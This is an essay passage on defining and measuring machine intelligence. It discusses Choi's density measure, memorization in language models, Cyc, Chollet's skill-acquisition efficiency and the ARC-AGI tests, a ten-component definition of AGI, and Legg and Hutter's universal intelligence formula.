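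Choi defines "independent" using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string on a fixed reference computer. A string of a million sevens has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits. Two outputs are independent if having one doesn't make the shortest program for the other appreciably shorter. Two separate runs of coin tosses are independent, but a run and the same run backwards are not.

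Multiplication shows how the measure works. A table of all products of two single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. The method taught in school uses the same table plus rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits. Choi estimates that those rules take about 100 bits, for a total of 800. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, and log₂ 10²ⁿ is about 6.6*n*, so the method's density is 6.6*n* / 800. The table below compares this method with a lookup table that stores every product.

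| Digits in each number | Density of the lookup table | Density of the multiplication method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.08 |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.8 |

For single digits, the lookup table does slightly better because the method's rules for carrying go unused. As the numbers get longer, the table's density falls towards zero, while the method's rises without limit. Choi gives 0.00005 for the two-digit table, apparently because he switched to base-ten logarithms and allowed only 7 bits for products that need 14, but the trend is the same either way.

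Choi uses this difference to distinguish memorizing from knowing. A system memorizes if its description grows with the number of its outputs, and knows a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without bound. By this standard Blockhead memorizes, and its density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Choi also uses the distinction to answer John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding.

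An adder circuit falls between the two. It adds two binary numbers of a fixed length, using a small group of logic gates for each column. Choi counts a gate as about 4 bits of description, so a 32-bit adder with five gates per column takes 640 bits to describe. It accepts 2⁶⁴ pairs of numbers, which gives a density of 64 / 640, or 0.1. Doubling the width to 64 bits doubles both numbers in that ratio, so the density stays at 0.1. Choi therefore says that the circuit computes sums without knowing addition.

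That verdict depends on what Choi includes in the description. A circuit could instead use one group of gates for every column in turn and keep the numbers on a long tape. Choi doesn't count the tape, so by his standard this circuit knows addition. Its sums are exactly the same, so he is crediting it for reusing one rule.

### A program that only copies its input

Reusing a rule is not always a sign of intelligence. For example, a program that prints whatever a user types might have a description 100 bits long. If the user types two *n*-digit numbers, the program has about 10²ⁿ possible outputs, so its density is 6.6*n* / 100. This density grows without limit as *n* increases, and it is always eight times that of the multiplication method.

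Choi's independence condition doesn't exclude the copying program, because copies of two unrelated inputs are as unrelated as the inputs themselves. The condition does exclude a pseudo-random number generator, in which each output looks random but determines the next. The copying program also has the kind of rule that Choi says every knowing system repeats, since it copies one character at a time until it reaches the end.

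Choi's formal definitions of density and knowing don't require outputs to be correct, so a program that copies its input can't be excluded on that ground. His abstract does speak of correct outputs, but he later confirms that the density "makes no reference to correctness". His second measure, contextuality, is high when an output is easy to predict from its context, and he says that it combines correctness with independence. But if the context includes what the user typed, as it does for a language model, no output is easier to predict than a copy, so the program would score high on contextuality too.

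Choi brings correctness back when he discusses a source of truly random outputs. He accepts that such a source technically meets his definition, and says that correctness then decides whether its outputs are directed at a domain. Under that rule, the copying program no longer counts as knowing multiplication, since it answers "34 × 27" with "34 × 27". But it still counts as knowing how to copy, and it has a higher density at copying than the multiplication method has at multiplying. To avoid calling it more intelligent, we would have to say that some tasks demand more intelligence than others, which the formula doesn't do. Somebody also has to decide which outputs are correct, although Choi says that his measure doesn't require anyone to specify goals.

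### Storage in the denominator

Even with this flaw, Choi's formula is instructive because it counts storage against intelligence. Extra stored bits raise a system's score under a resource definition, but lower it under Choi's measure unless they make many more outputs possible. François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system gains new skills likewise gives less credit for skill that relies on more built-in knowledge.

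However, counting storage only against intelligence goes too far. No short rule generates the capitals of the world or the safe doses of a thousand drugs, so a doctor has to memorize the doses. This lengthens the doctor's description but adds very little to the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. By Choi's formula the doctor therefore becomes less intelligent per bit, which makes the formula a poor way to choose a doctor.

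Stored answers also save time. A child who remembers that 3 × 4 is 12 answers faster than one who adds 3 four times. Choi accepts this, and says that brains and language models have low densities partly because they store many ready-made results and partly because they cover many domains. He therefore puts more weight on whether the density keeps growing than on its value. But this places both a human brain and an 800-bit multiplication program in his top class, and the measure doesn't show which is more intelligent.

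### Memorization in language models

Choi says that language models know their domains, but some critics think the models are closer to very large lookup tables. One difference is easy to test, because a table has no answer for an input it doesn't contain. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12.

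Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As they added more strings, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the storage for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity by only 9 percent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The limit also depends on the set-up, since a similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

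At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorize about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). That is about one bit for every 520 tokens, so the model cannot be a lookup table of its training text.

Limited storage may help models generalize. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached their storage capacity. When the text exceeded that capacity, the models memorized less about each passage and became better at predicting passages they had never seen. One explanation is that a model at capacity can improve only by storing what many passages have in common.

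The same shift can happen during a single training run. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which a network learned modular addition, the kind we use with clocks, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorized the examples, then developed a general method, and finally lost the memorized answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) surveys experiments on how language models behave and what happens inside them, and concludes, with some qualifications, that the models are more than approximate lookup tables.

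Large models do memorize some texts, though. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books by giving them short passages and measuring how likely they were to continue them word for word. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce nearly all of it from the first few words.

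A model can also rely on memorized material for some tasks more than others. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the parts of a model's weights that it used mainly for reciting training text, and removed them. They then compared the model's performance with what it had been before:

| Task | Performance kept after the removal |
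|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a text supplied with the question | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as it had before the edit, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized such sums or whether exact calculation depends on narrow, specialised parts of the network. The edit barely affected logical reasoning, which would be surprising if the model did it by reciting from memory.

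Memorized answers cannot explain most of the arithmetic that models do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that leading models got more than half of multiplications right with numbers of up to eight digits, though all the models failed at 15 digits. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, over 500 times the 15 trillion tokens in the training set.

Language models multiply much more accurately when they write out the steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8 percent of multiplications right when it reasoned at length and 14.2 percent when it reasoned as little as possible. If GPT-5 were looking up finished products in a stored table, the amount of reasoning would make no difference. It may still recall the individual steps from memory, as a person who has learned the times tables does.

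When a small model in *Close enough?* (2026) got the tens digit of an easy product wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 94 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent by chance. The model had apparently worked out something about the answer. Another small model, Gemma, didn't show this pattern.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether models know addition in Choi's sense. They asked models to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. All the models became less accurate as the numbers got longer, even though one short rule covers every length. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

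Most of the errors were slips in applying the rule. Sometimes a model misaligned the two numbers. At other times it carried a one when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when the column added up to 10. These two kinds of mistake account for 63 percent of GPT-5's errors and 88 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's. Several models behaved roughly as if they had the same small chance of a slip on each column that added up to 9 or 10. A 75-digit sum has about 15 such columns, so a model that handled 98 percent of them correctly would get the whole sum right only about 74 percent of the time.

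A lookup table would not fail in this way, since it would give the right answer to every sum it contained and no answer to the rest. The models seem to have a general method that they apply unreliably. People are much the same, and few could add a long list of 75-digit numbers without a mistake, even on paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a few lines of Python to do the sum. It still made occasional mistakes, either by not using the code or by copying the result incorrectly.

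## Accumulated knowledge and the ability to learn

The case for counting accumulated knowledge as part of intelligence itself is stronger than the case for the other three quantities in a resource definition. A doctor who knows which drugs interact badly will treat patients better than a brilliant person who knows no medicine. Many AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s thought that knowledge was most of what a machine needed, and one of them spent almost forty years putting the idea into practice.

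### The knowledge principle and Cyc

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991) that a system performs intelligently mainly because of the specific things it knows about its subject, including facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb, and that how it reasons matters much less. They called this the "knowledge principle". Their evidence came from expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. One, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics by chaining together a few hundred if-then rules. In a 1979 trial, outside experts rated treatment plans for ten patients without knowing who had written them. They gave MYCIN an acceptability rating of 65 percent, while five Stanford specialists got between 42.5 and 62.5 percent.

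Expert systems worked poorly outside their own subjects. Lenat liked to say that a program for skin diseases, if told about a rusty old car, might diagnose measles. He and Feigenbaum concluded that a system also needs broad everyday knowledge to fall back on. They also argued that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so a system that knows little can learn little. For example, someone who has never heard of money would learn little from a news report about a bank robbery.

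Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 to supply this everyday knowledge. His team wrote down, in a logical language, what encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows it, such as that people stop buying things when they die. Lenat expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to understand ordinary text and would then learn mostly by reading.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith replied in the same issue with *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. He complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from a plausible hunch about knowledge to a detailed engineering plan without working out what knowledge is. They treated it as a stock of written statements, but what a statement means often depends on who is using it, where, and for what purpose. "The shop closes in an hour" is no use to anyone who doesn't know which shop is meant or when the sentence was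 spoken. Smith also thought that knowing things involves taking part in the world, which an encyclopedia's readers do but the encyclopedia does not. Cyc's builders partly addressed the point about context by dividing its knowledge into thousands of separate contexts, so that the statement "vampires exist" could be true in the context of *Dracula* without being true elsewhere.

When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of statements, the product of roughly 2,000 person-years of work. Companies and hospitals had used it for specific tasks, but it never became able to learn mainly by reading. If Cyc held 30 million statements of 1,000 bits each, it stored about 30 billion bits, roughly as much as a language model with 8 billion parameters can memorize. Such a model can discuss almost any subject in ordinary language, which Cyc never could, so the number of bits a system stores is a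 poor guide to what it can do with its knowledge.

Cyc's record is stronger evidence against Lenat's method than against the knowledge principle. Language models contain a great deal of knowledge, and it clearly helps them. But their makers started with a general learning method and used it to acquire that knowledge, whereas Lenat hoped that enough knowledge would eventually make learning possible.

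### Crystallized and fluid ability

Psychologists have long separated what people know from how well they cope with something new. Raymond Cattell proposed the distinction in the 1940s. Crystallized ability is what a person has already learned and can use, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Fluid ability is how well a person solves problems on which earlier learning is little help. Legg and Hutter give a typical test item for fluid ability, in which a person sees a circle in a box, then a circle with a cross in the middle, then a circle with a triangle inside, and has to say which shape comes next. The modern Stanford-Binet intelligence test scores knowledge and fluid reasoning separately. Fluid ability usually starts to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary often keeps growing into a person's sixties.

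Among people, the two abilities are correlated. Cattell proposed that people use their fluid ability to learn, so those who reason well end up knowing more. This is why a vocabulary test is a surprisingly good guide to a person's overall IQ, but it works only because people grow up hearing broadly similar amounts of language and have to work out most word meanings for themselves. The test would not measure the intelligence of a dictionary, which contains definitions without having worked them out. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about memory and arithmetic. People once regarded both as hallmarks of intelligence, and some IQ tests still include them, but they are trivial for a computer.

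Accumulated knowledge is therefore a fair proxy for intelligence among people with similar opportunities to learn, but a bad one for comparing systems that have read a trillion words with systems that have read a few hundred books.

### Adapting with too little knowledge

Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" here means that the system has finite hardware, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and have deadlines, and that the system has to accept information and questions its makers did not foresee. Block's conversation machine does not meet this definition because it never has to adapt. A program that sorts lists by a fixed method does not meet it either, however fast it is.

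Legg and Hutter's objection to putting resource limits in a definition is persuasive about processing power and storage, but it doesn't apply to the other half of Wang's condition, insufficient knowledge. Even AIXI, the ideal learner from which they derived their own measure, works with insufficient knowledge. It has unlimited computing power, but it begins without knowing which world it is in and has to find out from experience.

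Legg and Hutter disagree with Wang mainly about a system that already knows everything relevant. Legg and Hutter judge by performance and would rate it very highly if it did well in enough environments. Wang would say that it doesn't need intelligence. Ordinary usage seems divided, since we call people intelligent both for mastering a subject and for picking up a new one quickly.

### How to buy skill

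In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) agreed with Wang that the ability to adapt is important, and also argued that a program can score well on a test without being intelligent. An engineer could work out how to solve one kind of IQ question and write the solution as a program. The program would then answer every question of that kind, but nobody would call it intelligent, because the engineer did the thinking needed to solve them.

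Training data can substitute for knowledge that an engineer builds in. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with good responses to them, and responds to each new situation by copying the response to the most similar one in its memory. The program can barely generalize, but if its developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for any video game, they can keep adding them until it plays as well as they like. Developers can therefore raise a program's skill with either prior knowledge or data, and a score alone doesn't show how much of each they used.

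Chollet's best example was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It played a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. A strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first try. When OpenAI let the public play against the system, people who were not champions within days found ways to beat it reliably.

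The argument also explains why we are right to be impressed by a human chess champion. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and probably at learning other things too. We can't infer the same about a chess program without knowing how it acquired its skill.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

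score = skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

The last three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing from the system's initial state and the simplest program that handles all the training examples. It is high when the test requires something that was not needed in training.

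For example, suppose Ana and Ben are learning a card game, and the shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. Both already know 200 of these bits from other games, and their practice games contain the other 800. Ana learns each lesson the first time she sees it, while Ben needs to see it six times. The measure counts all six because the lesson is still new to him each time. They end up playing equally well. Suppose also that half of what a good player needs is in neither what they knew at the start nor the simplest strategy that would have won the practice games. The table also includes a program whose author wrote in all 1,000 bits.

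| | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Ready-made program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A tournament would rank all three equally. Chollet's measure scores Ana five times as high as Ben and the ready-made program at zero, because nothing in the game is new to it. The full version averages such scores over many tasks and possible courses of training, weighting each task by how much we value it. Chollet accepts that the choice of tasks and weights is subjective.

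Only relevant knowledge lowers the score, so knowing the world's capitals barely lowers Ana's. Choi's intelligence density, by contrast, penalizes all stored information. Chollet's formula doesn't include computing power, so a learner that used a year of supercomputer time on each lesson would score the same as one that thought for a second. Chollet mentions that the measure could include computation, time, energy or risk, but he leaves them out because he thinks efficient use of information is the more useful target for research.

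The formula is also impossible to apply exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet presented it as a guide for designing tests and said that other definitions may be just as valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. This seems right. A retired judge may learn slowly but still give wise advice on a difficult case. People have long called that ability intelligence, but the measure does not count it.

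### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet built a test to go with the definition. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles rely only on ideas that people have from infancy or soon after, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

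He reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. LeGris and colleagues at New York University later tested over 1,700 people, who averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles. The language model GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5 percent in 2024, even though training compute had increased enormously. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, reached about 88 percent at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96 percent for about $7 per puzzle.

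ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles more often combine several rules. At least two people solved every puzzle, and the average test-taker got about 60 percent. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits computing power and bars internet access, scored 24 percent at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner scored 91.25 percent and three other teams passed 85 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87 percent on the public leaderboard using four graphics chips for twelve hours. At a rental price of about 70 cents per chip-hour, that is about 14 cents for each of the 240 puzzles.

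ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all the games. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 percent in a set-up that let it keep its earlier reasoning, at a cost of about $19,000 for the whole test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

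| Test | People | Early machine scores | A leading score and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average | 0% (GPT-3) | 96%, about $7 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | about 60% on average | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 87%, about 14 cents per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | every game solvable | under 1% | 99.9%, about $19,000 for the test |

Cost matters here because two systems can reach the same score with very different resources. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe their program, which uses no neural network and scores 13 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, close to the third-best private score of 2025. It takes 30 seconds on an ordinary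 processor and costs over 5,000 times less than the system that earned that private score.

### What the results say about Chollet's argument

The history of ARC-AGI-1 supports Chollet's main claim. Between 2020 and 2024, developers used more data and computing power to make their models much more skilled, and scores on many other tests rose sharply, but the models hardly improved at puzzles they could not prepare for. Their scores on these puzzles jumped when they began to work on each one at length before answering. In early 2026, the newest models still did poorly on the puzzles if they had to answer without such reasoning.

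Small systems have also shown that the puzzles don't require vast knowledge. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. CompressARC, which ARC Prize honoured in 2025, learns only from the puzzle it is given and solves 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1. In the 2026 competition, a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, scored 36 percent on ARC-AGI-2, well above the previous year's winning score.

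Chollet was less successful in predicting what a solution would look like. He wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle the test. He expected a solver to search through programs written in a special language whose designers had built in the basic ideas of objects, numbers and geometry. Frieder's agents write and test programs for each puzzle, much as Chollet suggested. But they run on a general language model, which was built with deep learning and learned those basic ideas during training.

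Chollet's own argument that extensive training can produce skill without intelligence also applies to the high scores. Anyone can now study the published puzzles and generate thousands more like them, and the winning team of 2025 trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. Keeping the test puzzles private stops developers from storing the answers, but it doesn't stop them from training their systems on similar puzzles. The score measures skill, the top half of Chollet's formula, but leaves out much of the bottom half, which covers prior knowledge and experience. ARC-AGI-3 accounts for experience better because it counts a player's actions within each game, but it still doesn't measure what the player knew beforehand.

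It is also unclear how much the tests reveal about intelligence beyond the tasks they contain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything else. GPT-5.6's results give some reason to doubt that they do. In July 2026 it scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a result that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous, but it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades.

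ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas. The foundation's stated aim has always been to find tasks that remain easy for people and hard for machines, though critics may see the new test as moving the goalposts. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so passing one test can show only that machines have closed one gap with people.

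### A definition with ten components

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took a broader approach that includes both knowledge and fluid reasoning. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's distinction. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. One version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that concern the body or senses such as smell, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and based their ten components on the rest.

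Each component is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The components break down into narrower abilities, which anyone can test with questions like those psychologists give to people. For example, a tester can ask whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or check whether the system remembers a story after a delay.

| Component (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
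|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Five of the ten components sound like computing resources: knowledge, working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. GPT-5 gained only 3 points over GPT-4 on these five, compared with 27 on the other five. But the names can be misleading, since "long-term memory storage" means the ability to form lasting new memories from recent experience. Both models score zero on it, although they run in data centres with almost unlimited disk space and would get full marks if it measured storage capacity.

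The equal weights are hard to justify. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, but the psychological theory doesn't imply them. In studies of people, on-the-spot (fluid) reasoning is more closely tied to general intelligence than speed is. If on-the-spot reasoning counted for half of the total and the other nine components shared the rest, GPT-4 would fall to 15 and GPT-5 would rise to 63. If memory storage counted for half instead, GPT-5 would get 32. Anyone who uses the score to judge how close we are to AGI therefore has to defend their choice of weights.

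Adding up points also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so a system that could never remember anything from one day to the next could still score 90. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. GPT-5's ability is surely somewhere between these two results, and the table of ten scores describes it better than any single total.

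Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. A person who can recite long strings of digits backwards probably has a good working memory, which helps with many other tasks, but a computer program can be written that does only this. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing many narrow abilities, but the theory they rely on describes how people differ from one another.

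### Learning without changing the weights

The zero for memory storage raises the question of whether today's models learn at all after training. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters, or weights, before releasing it, so nothing that happens in a conversation changes them. The model can still use everything that came earlier in the conversation, and many systems also let it write notes and run programs it has saved.

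Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 learns to play the test games without training any weights on them. Each agent tries a short series of actions, records the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out, and saves useful programs in files. When the conversation grows too long for the model to handle, the agent continues from its files. The system scored 76 percent on the public leaderboard with a single graphics card, though nobody had explained the games to it.

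A model's performance depends heavily on how much it can carry forward from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. An alternative set-up also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses that reasoning when it gets too long.

| Model | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
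| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar gain for GPT-5.6. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 percent to 100 percent by building a more elaborate system around it, though NVIDIA ran its own test and the result isn't directly comparable with ARC Prize's. Each pair of results comes from the same weights, so training compute cannot explain the difference. The better result doesn't always take more computing, either. The cost of GPT-6 Astra's run fell from $26,000 with notes only to $19,000 with its reasoning kept, because it solved the games in fewer moves.

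Chollet's definitions don't require the model itself to change for this to count as learning. He describes an intelligent system as a state together with a fixed procedure for updating that state after each experience, and he doesn't say where the state has to be. In an agent like Frieder's, the state is in the conversation and the files, and the frozen weights are part of the procedure that updates them. Wang's definition doesn't mention weights either. If a system gets better at an unfamiliar game by playing it, it has adapted, whether the improvement is in its parameters or in a text file.

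A better objection is that the credit belongs to the people who built the surrounding software, but that depends on what the software does. If it contained hints about the games, the builders would have supplied the skill behind the score themselves, as Chollet described. Keeping a record of the model's own reasoning is more like giving someone paper to work on. Even then, the score belongs to the whole system, and it is hard to say how intelligent "the model" is without specifying its memory and tools.

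Learning of this kind has limits that learning in the weights does not. Someone who reads and hears 50,000 words in a working day would fill a million-token conversation in about three weeks. After that, an agent has to condense its record or search through it, and it can lose details that nobody recognised as important at the time. Notes are also a poor way to pass on a practised skill, such as riding a bicycle.

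Henry Molaison is probably the closest human case to a frozen model. After brain surgery in 1953, he lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, slightly above his score before the operation. He could follow a conversation and solve new problems as long as he kept his attention on them, but he had to be introduced to his doctors again at every visit. Most people would still consider him intelligent, although his memory loss would probably have kept him from being hired for a job that took more than an hour to learn.

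## Goals in definitions of intelligence

Chollet's measure and the ARC tests work only because someone has decided what counts as solving a puzzle. Measures of storage, processing power and bandwidth include no such standard. Suppose two identical data centres store the same library of chemistry papers. One runs a program that uses the library to design antibiotics, while the other repeatedly counts to a billion at full speed. Both hold the same number of bits and the same text, and perform the same number of operations per second, so a definition based on resources ranks them as equally intelligent.

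We can tell a capable machine at rest from an incapable one only by asking how well each would do if given a task, and that question already involves goals. A sleeping chess champion is still a strong player because she would play well if someone woke her and set out the pieces. The second data centre would go on counting whatever anyone asked of it, so comparing it to her is a weak defence of that ranking. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they add that its intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence.

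### The ability to achieve goals

McCarthy, in *What is artificial intelligence?*, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the ...". This excludes everything else that helps people succeed, such as the crowbar a burglar uses to open a door. A fast processor does belong to the computational part, but it counts only as far as it helps achieve goals. McCarthy also wrote that if a program needs far more computation than a person to do the same job, its designers don't understand how to do the job efficiently.

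McCarthy called defining intelligence "not very fruitful" for AI (*Defining intelligence*, 1983), because researchers have to identify and study many separate mechanisms, such as searching, matching patterns and learning from experience.

Kurzweil defines intelligence as the best use of limited resources to achieve goals, which is a problem for anyone who cites him in support of the identity claim. He counts calculations per second in his forecasts, but under his definition those calculations are only resources, and a machine that wastes them is no more intelligent for having them.

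Neither definition explains what a goal is. Matuschak's reading notes, *Rich Sutton*, summarise a 2016 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton asked whether a thermostat has one. Sutton took his answer from Dennett, that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps an observer understand what it does. This helps little with a thermostat, since one sentence about a switch explains everything it does. It is much more helpful with a chess program, because anyone can predict that the program will try to win, even though hardly anyone could work out its next move from the code.

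If Sutton is right, goals depend partly on the observer, and so does any intelligence we define by them. One advantage of defining intelligence by resources is that a count of bits doesn't depend on the observer.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many environments. To express this mathematically, they model an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

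They used rewards because nobody can explain a task in words to a dog or to most machines, but a trainer can hand out treats. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. What earns the reward can be anything, from winning at chess to finding the way out of a maze. An agent's intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ.

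The terms have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It can be any that a computer could simulate, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
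- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would be marked wrong. If simple environments have more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations will do better on average.

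One of their simple environments is a playground slide. On each turn the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and gets a larger reward. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two turns, but a learner that looks only at its next reward will nearly always rest. A learner that looks two turns ahead will climb and score higher, and the same ability helps it in many other environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores below even the short-sighted learner because it can only play chess.

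The data centre that only counts would score poorly too, since its actions don't depend on what it observes. It would still score above zero, because some environments give rewards whatever an agent does. The formula therefore distinguishes between the two data centres, as a definition of intelligence should.

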